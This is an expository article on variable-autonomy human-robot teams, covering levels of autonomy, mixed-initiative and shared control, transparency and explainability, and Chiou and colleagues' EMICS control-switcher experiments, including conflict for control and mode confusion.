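# Transparency and explainability in variable-autonomy human-robot teams

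## What does it mean for a robot's autonomy to vary, and for the robot to be transparent?

A robot has variable autonomy if how much it does on its own can change during a task. For example, a rescue team might send a tracked robot into a partly collapsed building while its operator sits outside with a screen and a joystick. She can either drive the robot herself or mark a point on a map and have the robot's software plan a route there, steer around the rubble and stop on arrival. She can switch between these two settings during the search, and in some designs the software can also make the switch.

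Driving by hand suits places that the map shows badly and judgements that software makes poorly, such as whether a shape under a beam is a person. Sending the robot to a point lets the operator look away and brief the rest of the team, and it keeps the robot working when the radio link fails. Much of the case for having both settings comes from disasters. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) recounts that robot operators at the World Trade Center in 2001 made mistakes while short of sleep and short of sensor information, which dust and poor light had limited. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant ten years later, plant workers in hazmat suits drove military-grade robots for hours after brief training. The robots had some autonomous functions, but the workers did not trust them and drove by hand throughout, an instance of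 what researchers call disuse.

### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of its task it decides and carries out itself. The scale runs from teleoperation, where a person drives the robot directly from a distance, to full autonomy. The joystick setting is teleoperation. The map setting is high on the scale but below full autonomy, since a person still picks the destination.

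Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, trace the idea of variable autonomy to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels between manual and automatic control. Later authors divided this single scale by function. Beer and colleagues, writing about robots, split every task into sensing, planning and acting, and asked whether the person or the robot does each part. At one of their levels, the person and the robot both watch the surroundings, the person sets the goal and makes the plan, and the robot executes it, a division of work that a single number would not show.

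Critics object that the scale treats autonomy as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the robot gains, the person must lose. Shneiderman proposed two axes instead, so a system can score high on both human control and automation. Endsley objects that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to know enough to take over when she has to. This objection bears more directly on robots that change level mid-task. For example, after ten uneventful minutes on the map setting, the rescue operator may reach for the joystick without knowing which way the robot is facing.

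Based on their reading of the field, Reinmund and colleagues define variable autonomy as an interaction strategy in which the level of autonomy varies during operation in response to changes in context. The words "during operation" exclude many systems that, as Chiou and colleagues point out, offer several levels but make the operator choose one at the start and keep it.

### Who may change the level

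Under human-initiative control, only the operator may change the robot's level of autonomy, while under robot-initiative control, only the robot's software may. Under mixed-initiative control, both may change it, and each can override the other. The control switcher is the software that decides when the robot should start a change. It can be a simple rule, such as taking over when performance drops below a threshold, or a policy learned from data.

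A robot that can only request a change of autonomy level does not have initiative in this sense. Reinmund and colleagues describe a design in which the robot requested a change based on how likely it was to reach its goal, and the operator could refuse. They classify this as human initiative because the robot could not make the change itself.

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) gives the definition that the field now tends to quote. Under this definition, humans and robots take initiative from each other and give it up as the mission runs. "Initiative" can mean any element of the mission, from low-level motion control to the choice of goals. An element counts as mixed only if the person and the robot each have the authority to take it from the other. Jiang and Arkin added this condition because roboticists had borrowed their definitions from research on conversational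 software, and those definitions included one-sided systems. In many robots described as mixed-initiative, the person could take control from the robot at any moment, but the robot could never take it from the person.

Jiang and Arkin measure how mixed a team is by splitting a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and counting the phases that both the operator and the robot may take over. If the rescue robot's software can take over the driving but only the operator chooses where to search and by what route, the count is one. Chiou and colleagues claim a count of two for their own robot, for the driving and the choice of autonomy level, though the latter is not among Jiang and Arkin's three phases. Adding it is sensible, because the operator and the software can repeatedly override each other's choice of level, a cycle known as conflict for control.

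Jiang and Arkin also ask how control passes between human and robot. Explicit coordination relies on communication, such as a warning before the robot takes over, a request or a confirmation. In implicit coordination, each side anticipates the other without announcing anything, which works only if both have an accurate picture of the task and of each other. Jiang and Arkin regard the handoff as a weak point of any team, and their evidence comes from human teams. In one case, surgeons in Florida amputated the wrong leg after hospital staff miscommunicated while handing off a patient.

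### Taking turns and mixing commands

So far one side has been in command at a time. That is traded control. Sheridan and Verplank set it against shared control, in which person and computer are active together and the system combines their commands. A common way to combine them is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the human's command (for example, the joystick position), u_r is the command the robot's own planner would give, and u is the command that reaches the motors. The weight α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the robot's share of u. At α = 0 the operator teleoperates the robot, and at α = 1 the robot drives itself.

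Suppose the operator pushes the stick for 0.8 metres per second, while the planner has detected a ledge and commands 0.2. With α at 0.25, the robot moves at 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 metres per second. If α rises to 0.75, the speed drops to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The robot has slowed to just over half its earlier speed, although the operator has not moved her hand. Unless the screen shows her α, she cannot tell whether the planner, thick mud or a failing battery slowed the robot.

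Averaging can also produce a worse command than either the operator's or the planner's alone. If α is 0.5 and the operator steers left round a pillar while the planner steers right by the same amount, the turns cancel and the robot drives into the pillar.

The planner's command depends on the inferred goal, which is the robot's estimate of what the operator wants. In a widely used approach, which *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Dragan and co-workers, software uses the operator's movements so far to infer which object she is most likely heading for, then helps her towards it. When the guess is wrong, the help pulls her towards the wrong object.

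Mathematically, traded control is the case of blending where the weight α jumps between 0 and 1. Chiou and colleagues still separate the two because blending usually happens within one fixed level of autonomy, where nothing switches and the operator mostly has no say in how the system mixes the commands. That distinction is fair when α is constant but fits less well when α changes during the task. For example, one system in Hagenow and colleagues' review hands authority back to the person as the robot's vision degrades, so the robot's level of autonomy changes gradually.

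Whether shared or traded control is better remains an open question, and in driving the debate is long-running. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) reflect on ten years of debating the question in front of their students. They start from six known pitfalls of automation.

### The names

Researchers have not agreed on terms for variable autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers from 2010 to 2021, of which 30 defined the kind of autonomy they covered. Those 30 used six terms: adjustable, adaptive, variable, sliding, adaptable and dynamic autonomy. Some authors reserve "adjustable" for changes that the operator makes and "adaptive" for changes that the robot makes. Others use the terms interchangeably, and one paper treats sliding, adaptive and adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative control as the same thing. *A mini-review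 on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025) limits "sliding autonomy" to systems in which only the machine may change the level of autonomy.

The meaning of "variable autonomy" has shifted, even within one researcher's work. In 2021, Chiou and his co-authors used the term for switching between levels of autonomy. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*, a 2024 editorial by Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, also includes shared control and shared autonomy. *Negotiating Control*, by Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, describes variable autonomy as equipping a system with mixed initiatives, which, read strictly, would exclude every robot whose level only the operator can change.

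"Shared autonomy" has a similar history. According to Hagenow and colleagues, "shared control" came out of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, and "shared autonomy" appeared some twenty years later, also in space robotics, where engineers soon used the two interchangeably. An earlier survey by Selvaggio and others tried to distinguish them by who adjusts the level of autonomy, using "shared control" when the person does it by hand and "shared autonomy" when the system does it. The newer review by Hagenow and colleagues, of which Selvaggio is the second author, drops this distinction and treats the terms as synonyms. The term a paper uses is therefore a poor guide to how its robot works. It is more useful to ask who can initiate a change in the level of autonomy, and whether the person's commands are ever mixed with the robot's.

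### Transparency and explainability

Transparency is how far people can see a robot's state, intentions, abilities and limits. Explainability is how far the robot can give reasons for a decision in a form its audience understands.

A single switch of control shows the difference. The rescue operator has been driving, she pauses, and after some seconds the robot moves off by itself. If the screen reads "autonomy is on", she knows the robot's state but not why it took over. If it reads "I took over because you had stopped moving", she also knows the reason and can judge it. Perhaps she had stopped on purpose to listen for a voice. She can then see at once that the takeover was a mistake, take the stick back, and remember that long pauses trigger it.

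The longer message still omits where the robot is going and whether it can climb the slope in front of it. A planned route drawn on the map would show where it is going without giving any reasons. So a robot can display a lot of information without explaining its decisions, and even a good explanation of one decision can leave out everything else about the robot.

An explanation also simplifies what happened. Many control switchers compare the robot's current performance with its expected performance and act when the shortfall passes a threshold. "You had stopped moving" puts this in terms an operator can use in a hurry, but it is nearly useless to an engineer who wants to repair the switcher and needs the measured value and the threshold.

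*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents transparency as the amount of information that the vehicle shares with the person. This is easy to vary in a study, but it makes a screen crowded with sensor readings more transparent than a screen showing one clear line. That is hard to reconcile with any definition based on what people can see.

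How explainability relates to transparency is even less settled. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) describes the relationship in three ways in one passage on trust. Explainability is first a means to greater transparency, then a separate quality alongside it, and then, in the summary of the European Union's AI Act, one of several facets of transparency. Other facets in the Act are that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and that deployers should know the system's capabilities and limits. *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry* (2021), a review for the construction industry, reports that definitions vary between disciplines and calls the lack of a common language a key barrier to transparency.

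Two studies suggest that it is useful to treat the parts of transparency separately. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) tested three versions of an on-screen health bar, from low to high transparency, for robots that change their level of autonomy. The questionnaire asked separately whether each version made it easy to understand *when* to change level and *why*, since a display could do well on the first and badly on the second. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) independently varied explainability, legibility (how easily a watcher can read the robot's goal from its movements) and predictability. All three affected acceptance, and the study found no interaction between them. Explainability and legibility each affected both people's trust in the robot's performance and their moral trust in it, but of these two kinds of trust, predictability significantly affected only trust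 in performance. One would expect the three to have more similar effects if transparency were a single quantity.

### Measuring the operator's side

Transparency is for somebody, and experiments in this field usually assess that person in two ways. One is situation awareness: her grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The rescue operator has the first part if she knows that the robot has stopped. She has the second if she realises that it has stopped because a cable has snagged, and the third if she foresees that reversing will tighten the cable. (The situation-awareness-based transparency model sorts what a robot should display along the same lines.)

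Researchers measure situation awareness with rating scales, or by how well the operator performs a second task while driving. One team in Reinmund and colleagues' review inferred it from the amount of information on the screen, which is a measure of the display rather than the operator.

The other usual measure is workload, and the standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a trial, participants rate six things from 1 to 20: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, their own performance, and frustration. Hagenow and colleagues analysed 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024 and found that NASA-TLX was the most common evaluation tool. Many of the evaluations were small, with a median of ten participants, excluding papers with almost none.

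The questionnaire records how hard the work felt, so it cannot detect a false belief. An operator who wrongly thinks that the robot is steering itself (a case of mode confusion) may report a light workload until the robot collides with something. Behavioural measures are also hard to interpret. Across the studies in Reinmund and colleagues' review, different researchers took the number of level changes, or the time spent at each level, as a sign of reliance on the autonomy, trust in it, efficient interaction or effective interaction. Frequent switching might mean that an operator is using the robot skilfully or that she is struggling with it.

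### The 2024 survey and its five questions

In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) tied variable autonomy to meaningful human control over AI, and objected that official guidelines for responsible AI rely heavily on high-level statements. *Who's in charge here?*, a survey by Methnani, Chiou and colleagues (2024), examines transparency and explainability in robots whose autonomy varies. They argue that both matter especially in these robots because a poor or badly timed change in autonomy level can lead to errors, conflicts over control, frustration and eventually disuse. Yet to the best of their knowledge, research on such robots mostly overlooks both or does not consider them explicitly.

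The second half of that finding qualifies the first, because an interface with a light that shows the active level provides some transparency whether or not its designers use the word. Still, the review by Reinmund and colleagues is consistent with the finding. It lists thirteen constructs that researchers measure, including efficiency, safety, workload, trust and acceptance, but neither transparency nor explainability is among them. Broader work on people and autonomous systems has begun to address the problem. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) lists explaining a transfer of authority among the challenges that growing machine autonomy brings.

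Methnani, Chiou and colleagues propose breaking the problem into five questions: what the human-robot team's mission is, who the stakeholder is, what needs to be made transparent or explained, why the stakeholder needs it, and how to achieve it.

Asking these questions about the rescue robot shows that a demand for "more transparency" combines different needs. The stakeholders include the operator and an investigator who later asks why the robot hit a gas pipe. During the search, the operator needs to know the active level of autonomy, the reason for the last switch and the robot's destination, because she has to decide within seconds whether to override. A coloured border and a short phrase might be enough for her, since the search is urgent and reading takes time. The investigator needs to establish who was in command at the moment of impact and can take a week to do so, and would want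 a time-stamped log of every command and every change of level. Reinmund and colleagues found that studies of variable autonomy attend almost entirely to operators and leave out bystanders, passengers and everyone else the robot affects.

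## What happens when robot and operator both try to take control?

Chiou and colleagues ran two experiments on their own control switcher. The first went well, but in the second they encountered conflict for control, in which the operator and the software keep overriding each other.

The Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS) switches a wheeled robot between teleoperation with a joypad and a level called "autonomy", in which the robot drives itself to a point the operator clicks on a map. The operator can change the level by pressing a button, and EMICS can change it without her approval.

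### Why give the software a say

The work began with a robot whose autonomy level only the operator could change. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. Chiou's doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017), gives the results in detail. Operators took 413.6 seconds on average when they were free to switch between teleoperation and autonomy, compared with 429.6 using only teleoperation and 483.9 using only autonomy. They also had 0.57 collisions per run when free to switch, compared with 2.43 in pure teleoperation.

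So people can switch autonomy levels well when they have attention to spare. Chiou worried that an operator who is also doing a second task may be too busy to judge which level suits the situation, or even to press the button, just when autonomy would help her most. Software that monitors the robot's progress could make the switch for her.

The robot could also act when the operator has lost her radio link or is injured. Chiou and colleagues give this as a reason to want mixed-initiative control even if it is no faster than human-initiative control. They did not test this in either of their experiments.

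### Measuring lost progress

The switcher measures how badly things are going by comparing the robot's actual speed with the speed it would have on an ideal run.

The ideal speed comes from a second navigation planner, the "expert", which runs alongside the robot's own. The expert receives the robot's position, its destination and a map of the building. It finds the shortest route and works out how fast the robot should be moving along it. It receives no information about obstacles missing from the map, so its speed is an upper bound: what the robot could manage if the building were exactly as drawn. The raw error at time step t is

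e_t = s_E − s_R

where s_E is the expert's forward speed and s_R is the robot's own. The robot can reach 0.4 metres per second, but the error only runs from 0 to 0.1. The robot accelerates gradually, and a new speed command can differ from the current speed by at most 0.1. A robot that is standing still when the expert would have it drive off therefore has an error of 0.1, the maximum.

Speed fluctuates from moment to moment, and a switcher that reacted to every dip would be useless. EMICS smooths the error first:

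E_t = αe_t + (1 − α)E_{t−1}

E_t is the smoothed error. Here α is a smoothing factor, not the robot's share of a blended command as before. Chiou and colleagues set α to 0.06, so each update gives the latest reading a weight of 6 per cent and the previous smoothed value a weight of 94 per cent. The smoothed error therefore changes little after a single bad reading but builds up over a long run of them.

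They chose 0.06 by looking at what operators had done in the earlier study. They took the recorded runs and replayed them through a simple switcher that changes the level whenever E_t passes a threshold. They tried many combinations of α and threshold and scored each one on every run with a cost:

j = Σ|t̂_k − t_k| + c·p

The first term adds up the time gaps between the switches the software proposed (t̂) and those the operator made (t). The second adds a penalty p for each of the c proposed switches that fell more than five seconds from any real one. The total was lowest with α = 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second. The threshold is in effect an estimate of how much lost progress operators tolerated before they changed autonomy level.

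This is a sensible way to set the numbers, but it ties the switcher to the task in the recordings. Operators in that study had to cross the arena and return as fast as they safely could. They had no reason to stop and look at anything, so a stationary robot would nearly always have meant that the operator was busy with something else or the robot's navigation had failed. Chiou and colleagues also found that operators change level for reasons besides lost progress that the error does not capture. Some prefer one level, and some see a difficulty coming and switch before it arrives.

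### From a threshold to three rules

The first version of the switcher applied the threshold directly. In the 2019 preprint of their article, Chiou and colleagues describe a pilot test of it with a few people. The software switched far too often, and they judged it intrusive and impractical. The 2021 journal version leaves out this pilot test.

They replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, a method for writing rules in words such as "large" whose boundaries are gradual. An error of 0.07, for example, counts as "medium" to a degree of about 0.67 and as "large" to a degree of 0.25. The new switcher has two inputs, the smoothed error and the robot's current speed, and follows three rules:

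1. If the error is small or medium, keep the level.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the level.

The exception for reversing deals with a robot stuck in a corner. Such a robot makes no progress towards its destination, so its error is as high as that of a robot whose operator has abandoned it. But if it is backing up, somebody is probably trying to free it, and switching control between operator and robot partway through could cause a collision.

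"Change the level" means that control passes to whichever of the two, operator or robot, is not currently driving. The switch does not depend on which of them is more likely to solve the problem.

The rules also differ less from the threshold than they appear to. On the published curves, "medium" falls to zero between 0.065 and 0.08 metres per second, while "large" rises between 0.065 and 0.085. If the rule with the stronger support wins, the decision changes at about 0.074, just above the old threshold of 0.07. The two versions should therefore act at nearly the same point when the robot has stopped or is moving forwards.

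As a further safeguard, the smoothed error resets after every switch, and the software cannot start another switch for a couple of seconds.

### An operator stops to read a sign

Suppose an operator is searching an office and has sent the robot to the centre of the room. On the way, she notices a hazard sign on the wall. She can't read the letters, so she steers the robot towards the sign and stops it there.

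The expert planner still has the centre of the room as the destination and keeps calling for forward speed. The robot is stationary, so e_t sits at its cap of 0.1. If the smoothed error was zero when she stopped, then after n updates it is

E_n = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

The value is 0.006 after one update and 0.046 after ten. It passes the old threshold of 0.07 on the 20th update, when it rises from 0.069 to 0.071. The result of the fuzzy rules changes two updates later, at 0.074. How long this takes in seconds depends on how often the software updates, which Chiou and colleagues do not report.

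The switcher then changes the level to autonomy, and the robot drives off towards the centre of the room while the operator is still reading the sign. She presses the button to take back control. The smoothed error returns to zero and the software waits a couple of seconds. If she needs longer to read, the error rises as before and the robot drives off again. The pause spaces out the takeovers but doesn't remove their cause. Chiou and colleagues likewise found that the pause did not prevent conflicts, and concluded that these play out over several seconds.

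Suppose instead she stopped because a colleague asked her to mark a victim's position on a floor plan, and she has forgotten about the robot. The error is 0.1 and the speed is zero, as before. This time the takeover is welcome, because the robot continues its journey while she marks the plan.

The switcher cannot distinguish inspection from neglect because both give it the same error and speed values. A higher threshold would delay unwanted and welcome takeovers equally, and any other rule based only on error and speed would also treat the two cases alike. The software needs other information. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting where the operator is trying to go or detecting whether she is tired or occupied. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) presents a successor that uses information about the operator.

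### The simulated arena

Chiou and colleagues ran their first experiment in the same 11 by 13.5 metre simulated arena as the earlier study. Operators drove the robot from one end to the other and back, and each run included two difficulties. In one stretch, artificial noise in the laser readings disrupted the robot's own navigation. In another, the experimenter handed the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator had to say whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. Operators were told to put the cards first and drive only if they could manage both. A good team would teleoperate through the noise and use autonomy during the cards.

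Sixteen of the 24 people from the earlier study were available. Each did one run with mixed-initiative control and one with robot-initiative control, which used the same switcher but removed the operator's button. For human-initiative control, Chiou and colleagues reused the same 16 people's runs from the earlier study.

With mixed initiative, operators finished in 374.2 seconds on average, about 11 per cent less than the 418.5 seconds they took with human initiative. They got through a set of cards in 34.5 seconds instead of 40, about as fast as people who had no robot to drive. They also rated the workload lower, at 33.2 against 43.6 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The number of collisions did not differ significantly.

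The human-initiative runs took place seven months earlier, which weakens this comparison. When the operators first used the new switcher, they had already driven this arena and done this kind of card task. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have affected the results, though they doubt that it is the only possible explanation after such a long gap. They also point out that robot initiative, at 392.3 seconds, beat human initiative too. Operators had no button in the robot-initiative runs, so better-timed switching on their part cannot explain that result. This is a fair argument, but they could still have become better drivers, or quicker with the cards.

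The software may not account for the whole gain, because it started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run. For four of the 16 people it started none, so their runs differed from human-initiative control only in that the software could have stepped in. But a single takeover can save more than half a minute if the robot would otherwise have stood still through a full set of cards, and the whole difference between the two conditions was 44 seconds.

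Knowing that the software would step in may have mattered as much as the help it gave. In informal conversations, most participants told the experimenters that they trusted it to take over if necessary. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". With that trust, an operator can give the cards her full attention, which would explain both the lower workload and the faster card times, though practice would explain the faster times equally well.

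The comparison between mixed and robot initiative is cleaner, because the same people did both in the same round of testing and Chiou and colleagues varied the order. Mixed initiative was 18 seconds faster, a significant difference, so operators did better with the button than without it. Testing whether the software helps an operator who already has a button would require human-initiative runs from the same period.

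### A real robot in a university building

Chiou and colleagues ran the second experiment on part of a floor of the School of Computer Science at the University of Birmingham. The site had a long corridor, two offices and an open space, about 101 square metres in all. The operators sat elsewhere and could see the site only on a screen. They had to visit three search areas in a fixed order and return to the start. Each area contained a hazard sign and a victim, represented by a stuffed meerkat if living and a teddy bear if dead. After each area, the operator had to mark the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a paper floor plan, as a real rescue team might ask an operator to do.

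Most of the difficulties came from the building itself. Shiny surfaces deflected the laser beams, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the video and the operator's commands. The experimenters also narrowed the entrance to one office with a box that was not on the robot's map.

Twelve people took part, eight of them from the previous experiment. Each did one run with teleoperation only, one with human initiative and one with mixed initiative, in an order that varied between people, which removes the seven-month problem. The twelve were mostly male computer science students in their early twenties, and most had experience with video games, so they may have found driving easier than a tired rescue worker would.

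The averages from both experiments are as follows.

| Experiment | Who could change the level | Completion time (s) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run | Started by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator (older runs) | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 | none |
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator and software | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Software | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
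| Real robot, 12 people | Operator | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.08 | none |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator and software | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.08 | 3.42 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366.3 | 38.9 | none | none |

With the real robot, human initiative was the fastest, beating teleoperation by 38 seconds, a statistically significant difference. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. It averaged 21.6 seconds slower than human initiative, but with twelve people a gap of this size could be chance. The experiment is also too small to show that the two are equally good. Chiou and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from the comparison, which seems right.

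Times on the floor-plan task did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In the preprint, Chiou and colleagues take this as a hint that practice explained the faster card times in simulation, but caution that the two tasks were different.

The number of switches clearly rose, from 9.08 per run with human initiative to 15.08 with mixed initiative. The software started 3.42 of those and the operators 11.66, about 2.6 more than they made when they had sole control of the level. That increase is roughly what would result if operators had reversed three out of every four of the software's switches, but averages are not enough to prove that they did. In the simulation, operators also made about two more switches of their own with mixed initiative than with human initiative, and Chiou and colleagues report no conflict there.

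The participants' comments are more direct evidence. Many said they generally trusted the switcher because they had seen it make sensible changes. But they also felt it kept them from driving freely and was at times intrusive. Others thought it redundant, since they could easily press the button themselves.

### Did the conflicts cost time?

People for whom the software started more switches took longer to finish (r = 0.681). Chiou and colleagues offer two interpretations of this correlation.

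Conflict over control slows the team down. Each unwanted takeover interrupts the operator, who then has to notice it, take back control and find her place again. This takes her attention away from the search.

The other explanation is that slow driving causes more takeovers. The switcher responds to lost progress, so it will step in more often for a struggling operator. The switches may even have helped, if the same operators would have been slower still without them. A longer run also leaves more time for switches.

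The correlation of 0.681 does not favour either reading. It is also imprecise, because with twelve people the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.90. Each participant also did a human-initiative run, which could be used to test the second reading. If the people with the most takeovers were also the slowest in that run, when no software could interfere, slow driving probably came first. Chiou and colleagues do not report that comparison or how quickly operators reversed each takeover.

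The researchers still consider conflict for control the main reason mixed initiative did worse here than in simulation. They saw the autonomy level switch back and forth, participants complained of intrusion, and the number of switches rose. This is good evidence that conflicts occurred, but weaker evidence of how many seconds they added, because no participant used a version of the switcher that avoided them.

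### Two assumptions that failed

The design of EMICS rests on two assumptions: that the operator is willing to hand over or receive control whenever the software decides, and that whoever receives control can fix what has gone wrong. Both assumptions held in the simulation, because the task kept operators close to the expert planner's route, but both failed in the building.

Some operators did not want to hand over control while they were inspecting hazard signs. The experimenters had placed every victim and sign where the operator could see it from the centre of the area, and had told people to go no further. Some moved the robot closer anyway, to read the letters or get better light on the sign, while the software kept using the original destination. When the software took control during these inspections, the operators took it back.

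The second assumption did not hold at the doorway narrowed by the box. The expert planner's map did not include the box, so the planner still set a normal speed there. When operators struggled to get through, they built up a large error and the switcher gave control to the robot. But the robot had no better chance of getting through, because its own navigation slowed to a crawl or got stuck at the same spot. The rules can switch the level of autonomy in either direction, so a stuck robot would also build up a large error and return control to the operator. The level could keep switching back and forth without anybody pressing the button.

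Chiou and colleagues trace both failures to a mismatch between the operator's and the switcher's standards of ideal performance. The switcher measured progress along a route between known points, while the operator was trying to search a room or get past something the map did not show. Each could fully override the other, rightly or wrongly. The software overrode her wrongly when it had the wrong destination for her or lacked context about what she was doing. She overrode the software in these cases mostly because she experienced its takeovers as aggressive.

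They compare this with Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that, in shared control, assistance that was both forceful and wrong made people perform worse, and that people liked it less. Traded control lets the operator switch the assistance off and take over, which shared control does not, so the disagreement appears in the record as a series of switches.

Chiou and colleagues would rather keep the robot's authority to switch, even though human initiative had the best average time with the real robot. Without that authority, the robot could not switch when the operator is unable to act, which is the case that mixed initiative is supposed to cover. They suggest changing how the two sides use their authority, for instance by letting them negotiate a switch. An operator could then refuse to hand over during a manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation.

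### What the interface announced

Whenever the switcher changed the level of autonomy, operators heard an alarm, the same sound that signals engine failure in an aircraft. A synthetic voice named the new level, and a notice appeared on the screen. The screen always showed the current level and a map, with a blue arrow marking the robot's destination and a green line marking its planned route.

So the operator at the hazard sign knew at once that autonomy was on, and she could see where the robot was heading. In the previous section's terms, the interface was fairly transparent about the robot's state and intentions. But the alarm, the voice and the notice signalled the new level without explaining why it had changed. Chiou and colleagues describe operators who, even with all three signals, were confused about what to do while the level switched back and forth.

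A message such as "No progress towards the centre of the office" would have shown the operator that the software was still measuring progress towards the old destination. She might then have clicked a new destination next to the sign.

The software already contained most of the information needed for such a message. Its rules are close to plain English, and each takeover happened because the error was large and the robot was not reversing. Chiou and colleagues list transparency among the advantages of fuzzy logic because it makes the switcher's workings easier to understand. But this helped only the people who studied the rules, not the operators.

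However, the message would arrive with the takeover, too late to prevent the first one. The operator would learn why the software had acted, but the software would still have no sign that she was reading. Unless she responded by giving the software a new destination, the error would build up again as before.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that telling operators the reasons for a switch could make handovers smoother, and that transparency might help with conflicts over control. They tested neither idea. Both experiments used the same interface and alerts, so neither could compare operators who were given reasons with operators who were not.

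## What else goes wrong when control changes hands?

In a conflict for control, the operator knows that something is wrong because the robot keeps driving off, but other failures are harder to notice. She may be mistaken about what the robot is doing, or take control without knowing which way it is facing. Control may return to her while she is busy. She may trust the autonomy in places where it works badly, or never use it. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from aircraft and cars, and only some of it applies to a slow robot driven from another room.

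### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. A mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode, such as pushing the joystick to steer when the robot is navigating by itself. De Winter and colleagues count a mode error among the causes of the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill in 1967. The term did not exist then, and accounts simply recorded that the ship's master had noticed a lever in the wrong position.

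The best-known research on mode errors is about airliners. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, argue that flexible automation adds to the pilot's work, because the pilot has to choose a mode, know how it works, and keep track of which one is active and what it is doing. The flight computers they studied offered at least five ways of changing altitude.

In an earlier simulator study, the same researchers tested 20 experienced pilots, 14 of whom already flew aircraft with this automation. Just before take-off, the researchers asked how the pilots would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. They did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which, if left connected, would have pushed the throttles forward again. A label naming the active mode would not have helped them, because they did not know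 what the mode would do next.

Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides a descent. Two indications vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Some pilots also entered a new target and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use it. Five of the six who were new to the automation did this at least once, compared with two of the other 14. It is easy to make the same mistake with a robot that needs one click to set a destination and a separate button press to start driving there.

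Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something its users did not expect. Such surprises are more likely when software can change the level of autonomy by itself. An operator can forget which level she chose under human-initiative control, but under mixed-initiative control the software may also have changed it while she was looking elsewhere.

The robot in the previous section had only two levels, so its operators had far fewer modes to confuse than a pilot does, and it announced every switch with an alarm and a voice. A robot is more like an airliner if it has many levels or gradually shifts the weight between its own commands and the operator's. But even with two levels, an operator who knows that autonomy is on may not expect the robot to slow to a crawl at a doorway that looks clear on its map.

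### Losing track while the robot drives

People who supervise automation tend to look at less of what is going on around it, which does no harm until they have to take over. De Winter and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment by Flemisch and co-workers in which the car's sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road, while drivers who had been steering together with it stayed in their lane.

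Supervising does not always have this effect. Some studies have found that automated driving improves situation awareness in drivers who have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they no longer have to put effort into steering.

If the automation does give a warning, it must come early enough for the driver to respond. One review found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control from a car that has been driving itself. Mistakes go from common to uncommon as drivers get more notice. For cars that let the driver do something else on the way, engineers typically discuss 10 to 30 seconds of notice. A system that Mercedes-Benz announced in 2021 was designed to give ten seconds' notice, and worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

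A car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in ten seconds. The Birmingham robot, with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, covers at most four metres in that time, and it can usually stop and wait. Takeover times measured in cars therefore probably overstate the danger of a late handover to the operator of a slow ground robot.

A remote operator may need longer to get her bearings than a driver does. A driver who looks up sees the road directly, while the operator has to work out from a camera image and a map where the robot is pointing and what is behind it. If the robot stops, she has time to do this, but she also needs to know what route it took while she was looking away and why it stopped.

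She may also be out of practice. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and on target. Those who returned one or two years later did worse than at the end of their training but recovered within about 15 minutes. That delay may be acceptable in a job with regular refresher training, but a rescue robot may sit in storage for years, and its operator would spend those 15 minutes at the start of a real search. It is less certain that automation itself erodes skill, since the evidence so far is mostly correlational.

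### Handing control to someone who is busy

Chiou's control switcher gives the operator control without checking whether she is free. If the robot's navigation fails while she is marking a victim on a floor plan, the switcher gives her control of a robot she is not watching. She will hear the alarm, but she may be too occupied to attend to it.

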